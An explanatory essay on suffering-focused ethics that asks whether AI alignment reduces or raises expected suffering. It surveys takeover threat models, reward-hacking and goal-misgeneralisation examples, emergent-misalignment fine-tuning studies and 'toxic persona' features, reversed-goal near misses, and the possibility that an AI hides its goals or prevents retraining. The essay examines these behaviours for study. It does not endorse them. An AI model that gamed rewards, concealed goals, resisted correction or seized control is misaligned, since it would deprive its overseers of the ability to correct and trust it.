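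These are good objections to treating the theorem as evidence of a catastrophe, but they leave open whether AI systems would spread through space. Thorstad writes about the disempowerment of humanity, and an AI could respect everybody's rights on Earth while filling lifeless solar systems with machines. The scruples that stop people from robbing banks would not prevent this expansion, because taking an asteroid robs nobody. They would protect the workers only if the AI also cared about the minds it created.

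Resources can accumulate even if no single agent seeks power. Tomasik compares the world economy to a paperclip maximiser because it tends to produce more and more without any one person directing it. He thinks machines might first become useful trading partners, then put humans out of business and gradually gain political influence. One supporter of suffering-focused ethics suggests that an economy of competing AI systems might contain especially many minds that can suffer, because each system would have to model its rivals and react quickly to change.

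Thorstad's doubts still weaken the case for alignment. If even badly aligned systems rarely displace humanity, humans will usually decide what happens in space, so work to prevent a takeover will make less difference. And if an AI learns enough about morality to leave humans in charge, it may also learn that suffering is bad wherever it occurs.

### Would an indifferent AI use minds that suffer?

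Some human empathy probably comes from raising children and depending on others. Sotala and Gloor point out that a superintelligence without rivals might have no comparable reason to care about anyone else. However, its indifference would cause suffering only if it also had a use for minds that suffer.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik thinks robots would plausibly need something like stress or fear to avoid danger and cope with unfamiliar surroundings. Removing their physical pain might not end their suffering, because a robot devoted to its maker's goals could be distressed when it failed to achieve them. He imagines a robot that feels no physical pain when an enemy cuts off its head but is anguished that it can no longer help.

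But most of the work might not need such robots. Once a paperclip factory runs well, simple machines can repeat the same steps forever while a few intelligent supervisors watch for problems. The factory would have no predators, no hunger and little conflict. Tomasik quotes the philosopher Susan Schneider, who suggests that a superintelligence might do without consciousness. Humans seem to need consciousness mainly for new tasks that require attention, and few tasks would be new to a superintelligence with expert knowledge of every field.

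Scientific simulations are harder to dismiss, because an AI may not be able to predict an ecosystem or a brain without modelling it in detail. But Tomasik doubts that a computer smaller than a planet could simulate that planet exactly. If he is right, an AI that used billions of planets as computers could exactly simulate at most billions of others. It would probably run coarser simulations and concentrate its computing power on the parts that mattered to it. If those parts were the animals, the simulation might still contain suffering.

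An indifferent AI might therefore cause vast suffering while it explores, experiments and builds, but much less once its work becomes routine. The premise is most plausible for an AI whose goal keeps giving it new problems to solve.

### Human futures and machine futures

Humans care more about suffering than an indifferent AI would, but they also want more minds to exist. Friendship, adventure and art require minds that go on having experiences, whereas a paperclip requires nothing more once it is made. A human future might therefore contain far more minds than a machine future, and some of them would suffer.

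Tomasik compared the two using what he calls "made-up" estimates, in arbitrary units. The table shows suffering as a positive number, so a negative number means suffering prevented.

| Source of suffering | AI outside human control | AI guided by human values |
|---|---|---|
| Workers and components of programs | 20 | 30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | 80 | 60 |
| Extreme projects that humans would think crazy | 10 | – |
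| Wild animals and simulated nature | – | 3.2 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake, such as games | – | 100 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | – | 15 |
| Unforeseen ways to make the physical universe larger or longer-lasting | 100 | 70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | – | −50 |
| **Total** | **210** | **228.2** |

Tomasik does not give the totals, which are simple sums. He reaches no verdict and warns that the analysis has "huge error bars". A critic of Brauner and Grosse-Holz who drew on Tomasik's essay very tentatively thought it plausible that misaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering in space than humans would.

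The difference of 18 units is too small to support much confidence in the ranking. If games and similar simulations caused 80 units of suffering instead of 100, the human total would fall to about 208 and the ranking would reverse. The AI's goal matters even more. Tomasik notes that an AI trying to minimise something, such as cancer, might want a smaller universe. He would then change the AI's figure for enlarging the universe from 100 units to perhaps −50, which would lower its total to 60. However, he guesses that such AIs are less common than those trying to maximise something.

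The entries for unforeseen discoveries are among the largest in the table, but have very little evidence behind them. Without them, the human future still has the higher total, at about 208 compared with 110 for the uncontrolled AI, so the case that humans would cause more suffering does not depend on speculation about new physics. It depends mainly on the 100 units for simulations that people value. Tomasik chose that figure because there might be enormous numbers of simulations, not because he expects most of them to contain intense suffering.

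If humans would cause slightly more suffering than an uncontrolled AI, the argument for alignment becomes an argument against it. On Tomasik's figures, replacing an uncontrolled AI that is certain to settle space with one guided by ordinary human values adds about 18 units of expected suffering. If the uncontrolled AI had only a 90 per cent chance of expanding, its expected suffering would be 189 units and alignment would add about 39. A strict negative utilitarian would then have the same objection to alignment as to preventing pandemics.

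People who also value happiness could still favour the human future. Humans might deliberately create enough happiness to outweigh the suffering they cause, but a paperclip maximiser would have no reason to create happiness for its own sake. Tomasik's table leaves out this advantage because it counts only suffering.

### Following intentions and caring about suffering

An AI guided by ordinary human values could cause a great deal of suffering without malfunctioning. It might build violent games because people enjoy them, or give a sadist the computers he asks for. An AI aligned with its operator's intent does what the operator wants, but the argument that alignment reduces suffering depends on the AI having humane values, meaning that it takes into account the suffering of every being that can suffer, including those its operator has never thought about.

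If an AI aligned with humane values prevented nine-tenths of the suffering among workers and in experiments, nature and valued simulations, and stopped sadists completely, the 193.2 units from the first four sources would fall to 19.3. If the entries for unforeseen discoveries stayed the same, they would add a net 20, bringing the total to about 39, less than a fifth of the total for the uncontrolled AI.

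Alignment researchers do not know which kind of future their success would bring. The next table shows how likely humane values must be, given successful alignment, for alignment to reduce expected suffering. It assumes that all other aligned futures cause the 228 units of suffering in Tomasik's estimate.

| Chance that an uncontrolled AI would settle space | Minimum chance that an aligned AI has humane values |
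|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 80% | 32% |
| 50% | 65% |

The inputs are invented, so the percentages are not forecasts. They show that someone can accept Tomasik's pessimism about ordinary human values and still support alignment, if they think there is a fair chance people will extend their concern to digital minds.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide concludes that alignment with human intent is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent suffering risks. It is not sufficient because the people in control may be cruel, or may want to spread sentient life without doing much about its suffering. They might also write a definition of suffering into an AI's goals too early, and so leave out simple digital minds that they would have cared about after more thought. A small error in an AI's version of human values might also be dangerous.

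Alignment is also not necessary for preventing suffering on a vast scale, because an AI could disobey its operators without causing such suffering. For example, an AI whose training failed to make it obedient but gave it a strong aversion to causing pain might take over and ruin most of what humans hoped for, yet build only workers that feel no pain. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk guide, preventing suffering risks may require only rough control over an AI's preferences, which could be easier than complete alignment. Keeping malevolent people away from powerful AI might also be easier than controlling the AI itself, because human behaviour is easier to model. These narrower projects deserve priority only if other people would not complete them anyway.

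AI that obeys humans still has some value for people who want to reduce suffering. If humans remain in charge, they have a chance to think about how to settle space before they do it. Others can also try to persuade them to protect digital minds, whereas there may be nobody left to persuade after an indifferent AI has taken over.

### How hard is alignment?

Training can produce behaviour that the developers did not want. Thorstad gives several examples of AI systems that exploited a badly chosen reward. One system was rewarded for having few unwatered tomatoes in view, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Google DeepMind described another that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face when the system was not touching the block, so it turned the red block upside down.

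Even a well-chosen reward can teach an AI the wrong goal. One system learned to collect keys as well as to open chests with them. When researchers put it in a place with plenty of keys, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Another learned to chop trees as fast as possible where trees were plentiful, then caused deforestation in new surroundings.

Such mistakes may be hard to notice in more capable systems. Thorstad cites work from 2024 in which researchers identified interpretable features inside Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. This was progress, but Lee Sharkey and colleagues still described many open problems in understanding neural networks in a 2025 review. A system with harmful goals might also have reason to hide them.

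Thorstad nevertheless thinks that language models are a reason for optimism. He considers a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a language model he describes as far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the same goal. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and explained that its aim would be to end suffering and save lives.

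He argues that a system trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge is much less likely to misunderstand its task than one trained only to open chests. He also thinks that no known case of an AI learning the wrong goal comes close to what a catastrophic takeover would require, and that many of these cases involve very simple systems.

A model can understand why an action is wrong and still be willing to do it. Its answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a far more capable system would behave during a long task, with real tools and little supervision. A system that was hiding harmful goals would also have good reason to give the same answer. The conversation does weaken the older fear that an AI would do something monstrous simply because its makers could not write down every human value in advance.

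The Center on Long-Term Risk guide suggests that even if misalignment is not the most likely result, reducing its probability almost to zero could require a fundamental change in how developers build AI, such as much better ways of interpreting large neural networks.

Refusing to give humans tumours is also an easy moral test, because nearly everyone agrees that doing so is wrong. People disagree much more about whether a digital worker can suffer, and a model trained on human writing might be as indifferent to that suffering as some people are. Suppose a research project lowers the chance of an AI takeover by one percentage point, and an AI that took over would be certain to settle space. On the figures above, the project prevents about 1.7 units of expected suffering if the aligned AI that takes its place has humane values, but adds about 0.2 units if that AI has only ordinary human values.

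## Could alignment work make the worst outcomes more likely?

Alignment work that only partly succeeds could lead to a near miss, an AI whose goals concern sentient life but are slightly wrong. This outcome is missing from the basic argument for alignment, which compares a future run by an AI with humane values to one run by an AI with goals unrelated to sentient life. A paperclip maximiser would create minds only when they helped it make paperclips, but an AI trained to care about minds might fill galaxies with them, so a mistake about what is good for them would affect almost everything it built.

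Alignment could also make things worse without any mistake in the AI's goals. The AI might faithfully serve cruel or careless people, or a rival might exploit its concern about suffering by threatening to cause more of it.

### A reversed goal

The worst near miss is an AI that pursues the opposite of what its designers wanted. Suppose they express everything humanity values as a single formula, V, which gives every possible future a score. They tell the AI to maximise V, but a stray minus sign makes it maximise −V. It then seeks the lowest-scoring future it can reach, which is by definition the worst. An essay on Tomasik's website, Reducing Suffering, calls this case SignFlip. A more accurate formula would make the result worse. For example, if campaigners had persuaded the designers to include insects' welfare in V, the AI would torment insects too.

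Errors of this kind do happen. The Center on Long-Term Risk guide mentions a language model that OpenAI researchers were training in 2019 to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug made it produce as much of that text as it could. The essay's own example is a typing mistake from 2016, when hackers sent a fake security warning to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. A colleague who checked the message meant to call it illegitimate but typed "legitimate", and the hackers got into the account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

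Engineers can guard against a stray minus sign by checking repeatedly or by having independent teams specify the same goal. An AI with a reversed goal would also probably behave horribly in early tests, and its developers would switch it off unless it was already very powerful or hid its goal. The essay presents SignFlip as a toy example that is hopefully unrealistic.

The case still matters because the possible harm is so large. Suppose the future will contain, on average, a millionth as much suffering as physics allows. Giving an AI a concern for suffering could prevent that millionth at best, but if the concern were reversed, the AI would cause the maximum. On this simple calculation, the concern does more harm than good in expectation if the chance of reversal is above one in a million. People who want to maximise something rare, such as happiness, have less to fear from a reversal of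 that one aim, because an AI trying to minimise happiness would have little to remove.

Reversing a formula that counted only happiness would therefore be less dangerous than reversing one that also counted suffering. But if nobody reversed it, the AI would have no reason to avoid causing suffering.

### A flawed goal

A less extreme error is easier to imagine. People ask an AI to fill space with happy creatures, but it slightly misunderstands what makes a mind happy. The brains it builds are a little abnormal, and many have severe depression or anxiety. The essay calls this case MisconfiguredMinds. Each mind would probably suffer much less than if the AI's goal were reversed, because the AI isn't trying to hurt anyone, but there could be an astronomical number of them.

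Concern for animals could make this outcome worse. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion. If the computing power needed to simulate a brain is proportional to its number of neurons, an AI could simulate about 28 cows with the computing power needed for one human. Anyone who thinks a cow's suffering matters more than a twenty-eighth as much as a human's would then consider a universe of miserable cows worse than one of miserable people.

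A negative utilitarian goal would avoid this error, since it gives an AI no reason to fill space with minds. But it would not protect against a reversal, because negative and classical utilitarians agree about which future is the worst. The safest moral theory to give an AI therefore depends on which mistake its makers are more likely to make.

Kindness already backfires in similar ways on a small scale. Some Buddhists buy captive animals to free them, and the essay cites reports of organisations ordering birds in bulk from dealers while hunters waited to catch the freed birds and start again. Nobody would trap birds for release if people didn't care about them. Even so, human concern for animals presumably prevents more suffering than it causes at present.

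A flawed goal may also be better than an unrelated one. An AI that understood human values fairly well might avoid creating the worst agonies, such as those of an animal being eaten alive, while a paperclip maximiser would simulate them whenever they were useful. An AI with a mistaken idea of sentience might fill space with things that feel nothing, and so cause less suffering than one that understood it correctly. For these reasons, the essay leaves open whether near misses are worse overall than other outcomes.

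### Faithful service to flawed values

An AI can carry out its makers' values exactly and still cause vast suffering if those values leave some minds out. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* warns that aligning powerful AI with society's current values could make today's moral blind spots permanent. For example, an AI might keep ignoring simple digital minds long after most people have come to care about them.

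If the values taught to an AI leave out some minds, that AI might create more of those minds than an AI with unrelated goals would, though both would ignore them. Better teaching methods would not solve this problem, because they would preserve the omission more accurately. Waiting before making anything permanent would help more.

Research that makes AI obey its owners also makes it obey a malevolent leader. Careless owners are probably more common than cruel ones, and an obedient AI might build them a workforce that suffers because the owners never asked about the workers' welfare.

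### Threats against an AI that cares

A rival could blackmail an aligned AI, or any other power that cares about suffering, by threatening to torture simulated people. The aligned AI would never do the torturing itself, but the rival would have no reason to torture anyone if the AI did not care.

In *Hyperexistential separation*, an essay on AI design last updated in 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a full account of human values would also identify the worst future according to those values, and that this future would be the most effective threat against an AI that held them. Only another power could make such a threat, so an aligned AI with no rivals on Earth would be safe unless it met aliens. The risk is greatest if several powerful AI systems with different goals share control of the future.

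### How bad a near miss would have to be

An invented example shows when these dangers outweigh the benefits. Suppose a future run by a misaligned AI contains 100 units of suffering and one run by an aligned AI contains 20. Some alignment work makes misaligned futures ten percentage points less likely. Nine of those points go to aligned futures and one goes to a near miss containing N units. Expected suffering falls only if the suffering added is less than the suffering removed:

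9 × 20 + 1 × N < 10 × 100

This is true when N is below 820. Alignment work would still reduce expected suffering even if a near miss were eight times as bad as an ordinary misaligned future.

The result depends heavily on how the ten points divide. If a share f of them goes to near misses, the threshold is 20 + 80/f.

| Points to aligned futures | Points to near misses | Near miss must contain less than |
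|---|---|---|
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 80,020 units |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 8,020 |
| 9 | 1 | 820 |
| 8 | 2 | 420 |
| 5 | 5 | 180 |
| 2 | 8 | 120 |

If alignment work is as likely to lead to a near miss as to success, it could do harm even if near misses are less than twice as bad as ordinary misalignment.

The threshold also falls if aligned futures are worse than assumed. Suppose one aligned future in a hundred has a cruel owner and contains 5,000 units of suffering, while the rest contain 20. The average for aligned futures rises to about 70, and the threshold for a near miss drops from 820 to about 370. On Tomasik's made-up figures, a future guided by ordinary human values contains about 9 per cent more suffering than one run by an uncontrolled AI. A near miss would then have to contain less than about 22 units, far less than either of those futures.

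N is an average over many possible near misses, and a few terrible ones could dominate it. Suppose 100 units are a millionth of the suffering that physics allows, a reversed goal would cause all 100 million units, and every other near miss would cause 100. The average then passes 820 if more than about one near miss in 139,000 is a reversal. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a chance of one in 10,000 from one in a million, yet alignment work would be harmful only at the higher chance. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing which failures to prevent than for judging alignment work as a whole.

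The example also assumes that the work starts with an AI whose goals have nothing to do with human values. Reducing Suffering compares the risk of a near miss to the Laffer curve, on which tax revenue first rises and then falls as the tax rate goes up. The risk is close to zero with no alignment research, because nobody has tried to give AI human values, and zero with perfect research, because the attempt succeeds. The risk peaks somewhere in between, so whether more research raises or lowers it depends on which side of the peak we are on.

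There is some reason to think that careful research would lower the chance of a near miss. Companies want AI systems that do what customers ask, so they would keep trying to align them even if every altruistic researcher stopped. Efforts that only partly succeeded could produce near misses that better research would have corrected. Suppose the work in the example also turned one percentage point of existing near misses into aligned futures. The total chance of a near miss would then stay the same, and expected suffering would fall by 8 units no matter how bad near misses were.

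### Small changes that make a model malicious

Experiments on language models provide some evidence about how easily training can turn a well-behaved AI into a malicious one. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on about 6,000 requests for computer code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) report in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Models that Betley and colleagues trained on secure code did not behave like this.

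The experiment's best-known figure is a misalignment rate of about 20 per cent. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that this figure comes from eight questions chosen afterwards because they produced interesting answers. On 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had registered in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

The effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank. Good advice on the same subjects had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice, which is worrying because people are less likely to notice subtle mistakes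 in training data.

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with reinforcement learning, in which a model receives only a score for each answer instead of an example to copy. A score contains very little information, so they suggest that the training drew on some representation of malice the model already had. They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into components that people can try to interpret. From 2.1 million components, they picked ten that strongly controlled the misbehaviour, including one they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening this component made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

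In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did something similar with four models whose internals outsiders can inspect. Strengthening a single component raised misalignment rates to as much as 62 per cent. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these components, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

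These results support part of the near-miss objection. A model that learns from human writing what people value also learns what a villain is like, and a fairly small change in training can make it act like one. The experiments also show that a mistake in one narrow area of training can affect behaviour in areas that seem unrelated.

Later work suggests the effect is less general than it first appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, and scored over a million answers. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models did so in both training runs, and three more in one. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early prevented the misalignment while preserving at least 90 per cent of the model's new skill. However, the two consistently affected models were among the largest, with more than 200 billion parameters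 (the adjustable numbers inside a model). If larger models are more vulnerable, tests on small ones could understate the risk.

Remedies for misalignment may also be less reliable than they look. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless training examples to eliminate the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similarly quick remedy that depended largely on differences in the length of the training answers. After correcting for length, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which three other remedies reduced the misbehaviour, but some of it reappeared in response to particular prompts.

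"Malicious" also covers several kinds of behaviour. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models after training on 13 datasets, and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. Models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour could behave badly in very different ways. The study did not measure willingness to create minds that suffer, which matters most for a near miss.

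The experiments provide little evidence about whether a superintelligence would try to cause suffering. In most of them, researchers deliberately trained models on bad answers and then judged their replies to short prompts. A model can write like a villain without having any lasting goal, and villains in stories usually want power or revenge, not as much suffering as possible. An AI with a reversed goal would also pursue it constantly, whereas GPT-4o gave acceptable answers most of the time, even on the eight selected questions. However, researchers could retrain these models whenever they liked, and a superintelligence might prevent retraining.

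### Making the worst failures less likely

One remedy is to build corrigible AI systems, which let their operators change their goals or switch them off. Operators would then have longer to notice a flaw before it becomes permanent. This would help with flawed goals and with values that leave some minds out, but not with a cruel operator, who would be the person making the corrections.

Developers could also give early systems limited aims. For example, a first powerful AI might help countries avoid an arms race without containing a complete account of human values. Yudkowsky recommends that such a system avoid all major effects on the world except those its operators have approved. It would then avoid terrible outcomes without needing a description of them, and reversing its goal would not point it towards a fate worse than death.

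He accepts that a limited system could still kill everyone, because anything powerful enough to save the world is only a few changes away from something that could destroy it. But he thinks far fewer designs lead to a fate worse than death than to extinction, so it should be easier to stay well away from those designs. For an AI trained on labelled outcomes, he suggests using the same label for death and for anything worse, so that the AI does not learn to tell them apart.

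Designers could also give the AI a decoy by making it believe that the worst possible event is somebody writing a certain meaningless code on paper. If a fault reversed its goal, it would fill the universe with harmless paper, and anyone who wanted to threaten it would threaten to write the code. *Hyperexistential separation* explains that this would probably fail because the AI would realise that its objection was people's only reason to write the code, and would remove the objection from the goals of any successor it built. The designers could instead choose an event that would happen occasionally anyway, but they would have to make the AI care enough about it to keep the objection, and not so much that it neglected everything else.

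The advice to leave human values out of early systems is hard to apply to language models. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish specifications or constitutions that describe how their models should behave. These documents combine broad ideals of good conduct, which go against the advice, with specific limits and respect for human oversight, which are closer to it. A single misplaced minus sign could not reverse them, because they are written in ordinary language rather than as formulas for an AI to maximise. But training on human writing exposes a model to a great deal of material about cruelty, whatever its developers put in such a document. Keeping that knowledge out would require changing the training data, and might make the model worse at recognising when a user is asking for help with cruelty.

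Research on bargaining addresses threats more directly. Two AI systems that both want to divide some stars fairly might still go to war because one thinks fair means equal shares and the other thinks it means shares in proportion to population. The Center on Long-Term Risk guide describes work on bargaining methods that could avoid such a breakdown, and on ways for each side to reveal information that would make a deal possible. It also describes *surrogate goals*, changes to an AI's preferences that make conflict less harmful. For example, an AI might come to care as much about the destruction of some worthless object as about the torture of simulated people. A rival could then threaten to destroy the object instead, and nobody would suffer if the rival carried out the threat.

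A surrogate goal works only if the rival finds threatening it just as useful as threatening the original goal. It also resembles the decoy, so its designers would have to make sure the AI had a reason to keep it.

Technical design offers less protection against cruel owners. The guide suggests better security against hackers and stronger checks and balances inside AI companies, so that no malevolent person can take sole control of a system. Agreements between companies could help too. Measures against rare disasters do little to improve a product's everyday performance, so competing companies have a reason to skip them.

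One supporter of suffering-focused ethics, in an assessment last updated in 2021, expects alignment work to be roughly neutral or slightly positive for reducing suffering if researchers pay little attention to the worst failures, and strongly positive if they make a serious effort to avoid them. Part of the reason is that corrigible systems and more time to think appeal both to people who hope for a paradise and to people who fear vast suffering, though the two groups might disagree more if they thought powerful AI was about to arrive. The guide is more cautious and says it is unlikely that alignment work reliably reduces suffering risks.

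The worked example shows how much targeted work could matter. If a near miss contains 1,000 units of suffering, shifting the ten percentage points adds 1.8 units of expected suffering. If research on the worst failures cut that 1,000 to 500, the same shift would reduce expected suffering by 3.2 units.

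## What follows for people who are unsure or hold other values?

Most of the calculations about alignment so far have counted only suffering, and few people are certain this is the right measure. Someone who sees a 60 per cent chance that a suffering-focused view is correct and a 40 per cent chance that happiness matters just as much still has to decide which projects to support.

### Acting on more than one moral view

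One method is to maximise expected value across moral theories. We score each project on each theory, multiply each score by the probability that the theory is right, and add up the results. We call a view downside-focused if in practice it recommends making bad futures less likely, and upside-focused if it recommends making very good futures more likely. The scores below are invented.

| Project | Score on a downside-focused view (60%) | Score on an upside-focused view (40%) | Expected value |
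|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing pandemics | −10 | 1,000 | 394 |
| Research on suffering risks | 100 | 50 | 80 |

Preventing pandemics comes out almost five times as good, even though this person thinks it probably does slight harm. A *moral parliament* gives a different result. Each view gets seats in proportion to its probability, so of 100 imagined delegates, 60 are downside-focused and 40 are upside-focused. In a simple vote, research on suffering risks wins 60 to 40.

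The expected-value method accounts for how much is at stake on each view, but it needs a common scale, and it is unclear how one theory's units compare with another's. If we rescale the table so that the gap between the two projects is one unit on each view, the research has an expected advantage of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 units. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes several ways of setting the scale, such as treating the distance between the best and worst possible outcomes as equal on every theory. Philosophers have not agreed on any of them, or even on whether comparisons between theories make sense.

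Theories with enormous stakes can also dominate the calculation. Suppose someone gives a 10 per cent chance to a theory on which the best use of resources is 1,000 times as good as an ordinary one, 1 per cent to a theory on which it is 100,000 times as good, and 0.1 per cent to one on which it is ten billion times as good. These theories add 100, 1,000 and 10 million to the expected value of the best use, so the least likely theory contributes almost all of the total. Forethought concludes that methods with this result give too much weight to extreme upsides. Extreme downsides can cause the same problem. A lexical view that treats torture as infinitely bad will dominate the sum even if the view has only a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

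One supporter of suffering-focused ethics leans towards the parliament because the expected-value method would leave downside-focused views with almost no influence. But a simple vote lets 51 delegates with a slight preference overrule 49 who have far more at stake. Delegates who can bargain may do better. Suppose a third project, preventing an arms race in AI, scores 80 on the downside-focused view and 900 on the upside-focused one. The majority would lose only 20 units by giving up their favourite for this project, and the minority would gain 850, so the minority should be willing to offer a lot in return. The project also has the highest expected value, at 408. Where a project like this exists, people may not need to settle which method is right.

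They could also study population ethics for longer before committing. This is worthwhile if it is likely to change what they do, but some opportunities to prevent suffering may disappear in the meantime.

### Surviving first and deciding later

Uncertainty seems to give everyone a reason to prevent extinction. Bostrom argues that if we are deeply unsure about our ultimate aims, we should preserve humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and to steer towards it. Our descendants will probably know more than we do. If they conclude that the future will be bad, they can decide not to settle space, or even to have no more children, whereas nobody can undo extinction. This is the argument from *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open for people who will know more.

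*Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an extract from Rozendal's thesis, accepts that the choice is uncertain and that extinction is mostly irreversible, but argues that an option is worth having only if somebody will be able and willing to use it. To change course, future people would need enough power and coordination, and they would have to care about the beings who would otherwise suffer. A civilisation with all of these qualities would rarely be heading for disaster. The futures people fear mostly involve somebody who is powerful but unwise, or rivals who cannot cooperate.

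The option might prevent only a small share of expected suffering, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that our descendants will be wise and able to change course, and that 1 per cent of those futures would contain 1,000 units of suffering if nobody intervened. The option then prevents an expected 3 units. Suppose also that 20 per cent of the remaining futures contain 1,000 units. Nobody in those futures uses the option, so they add an expected 140 units, and keeping it open prevents only about 2 per cent of the total. The option can also do harm, since a small group might use it to end a civilisation that was going well.

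Supporters of suffering-focused ethics object to putting survival first and leaving the moral questions to our descendants. That strategy leads to action on a downside-focused view only if wise and careful people end up in charge, which is when such action is least needed. They argue that most expected suffering comes from futures that pass a point of no return before anyone compassionate has control, so people today may be better placed than their descendants to prevent it.

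However, the same author accepts part of the argument. Even a wise civilisation may have some suffering left to prevent. It may also discover that suffering elsewhere in the universe is a bigger problem than we thought, and that only a surviving civilisation can do anything about it. And if people decide after long reflection that happiness is worth a great deal, they will probably create a lot of it, so futures in which people come to accept upside-focused views may be better than we now expect. The author thinks these points make survival considerably more valuable to someone who finds upside-focused views fairly likely, but do not make it the top priority for someone who gives those views only a small chance. Some effective altruists have claimed that survival is the top priority even for someone who gives them a chance of between 1 and 20 per cent.

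Option value is a better argument for delaying lock-in than for ensuring survival alone. Temporary treaties on space, for instance, keep the choice open and raise the chance that somebody will be able to make it.

### Cooperation, and why it rules out raising extinction risk

Even someone who is certain of a suffering-focused view has reasons to consider what other people value. One supporter of suffering-focused ethics recommends giving extra weight to projects that are also good by the standards of other widely held views, and less weight to projects that are bad by those standards. One reason is common courtesy. Another is the idea, from Kant and Parfit, that we should ask what would happen if everyone in a similar position followed the same policy.

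Compromise also has practical benefits. Suppose two donors each have a favourite project that is worth 10 units to its supporter and −5 to the other donor. If both fund their favourites, each ends up with 5 units. If both instead fund a third project that each values at 8 units per donation, each gets 16. *Values spreading is often more important than extinction risk* (Tomasik, 2013) likewise advises people with unusual goals to seek such compromises instead of simply pushing for what they want.

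Cooperation also affects how people should prevent suffering. In the flawed paradise, for example, nearly everyone would support relieving the 1 per cent of people who are in misery, but hardly anyone would support preventing the whole future, even though that would remove just as much suffering.

Suffering-focused writers reject attempts to raise extinction risk for the same reason. Such an attempt would threaten everyone alive and defeat the aims of nearly every other moral view, and other people would welcome or at least tolerate many other ways to reduce suffering. These writers think morality includes respect for other people's goals as well as compassion, and that this respect rules out causing extinction even if compassion alone would favour an empty universe. Practical objections to such violence support the same conclusion, but respect for others is the stronger reason because it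 does not depend on the attempt failing.

People also disagree, more mildly, about whether to support work against extinction. The same writer considers supporting it part of a fair compromise because so many people care about it, even though it may slightly increase expected suffering. In return, communities that fund this work could offset the possible harm by also funding research on suffering risks. In the first table, preventing pandemics lowers value by 10 units on the downside-focused view and research raises it by 100, so a tenth as much research as pandemic prevention would offset the harm.

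### If happiness and suffering count equally

Most people who weigh happiness and suffering equally expect survival to be good, so they might seem to avoid these difficulties. Bostrom suggested that anyone trying to do good impartially should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. He called this rule Maxipok, for maximising the probability of an "OK outcome".

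*Beyond Existential Risk* argues against the Maxipok rule with an example in which terrorists have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century with engineered weapons. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also be more authoritarian and reduce moral and cultural diversity, making the whole future 5 per cent worse. Under Maxipok, the government is still the better choice because it prevents extinction.

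To see why this could be a mistake, let P be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K the average value of the futures that avoid it. If a catastrophe has a value of zero, an action x changes expected value, compared with a baseline b of doing nothing, by:

(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from improving the futures that avoid it. In the example, P rises from 0.99 to 1, so if K falls from 100 to 95, the total is 0.01 × 100 + 1 × (−5) = −4. The world government would be worthwhile only if it made the future less than 1 per cent worse.

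Maxipok would still be a good guide if nearly all futures were either excellent or almost worthless, because there would then be little to gain from improving futures in which civilisation survives. Forethought considers three reasons to expect this and rejects each.

Bostrom thought that many fairly good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible course. But an immortal dictator might never learn what is good, or might not care. Even people who have satisfied all their selfish wants might spend the rest of their wealth on a mistaken ideal, such as building endless temples to their god.

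Perhaps instead there is a limit to how good a future can be, and most surviving civilisations would come close to it. A hundred billion happy, free people living without war may already seem nearly as good as anything could be, and few would risk extinction for something better. This argument is meant to support putting survival first, but it could count against survival altogether, because there does not seem to be a similar limit on how bad a future can be. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Roughly 10^22 star systems are within reach. If one system is enough to get close to the best possible future, but every additional system filled with torment makes a hell worse, even a chance slightly above one in 10^22 that torment fills all of them makes survival bad in expectation.

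The last possibility is that the best use of resources is thousands of times better than any other, so that a future without it is almost worthless. Forethought is undecided about this, but points out that different groups may end up owning different parts of space. If people committed to the best use hold 30 per cent of the stars, the future achieves about 30 per cent of the possible value. Giving them another 1 per cent of the stars would be a real improvement, even though it would prevent no catastrophe.

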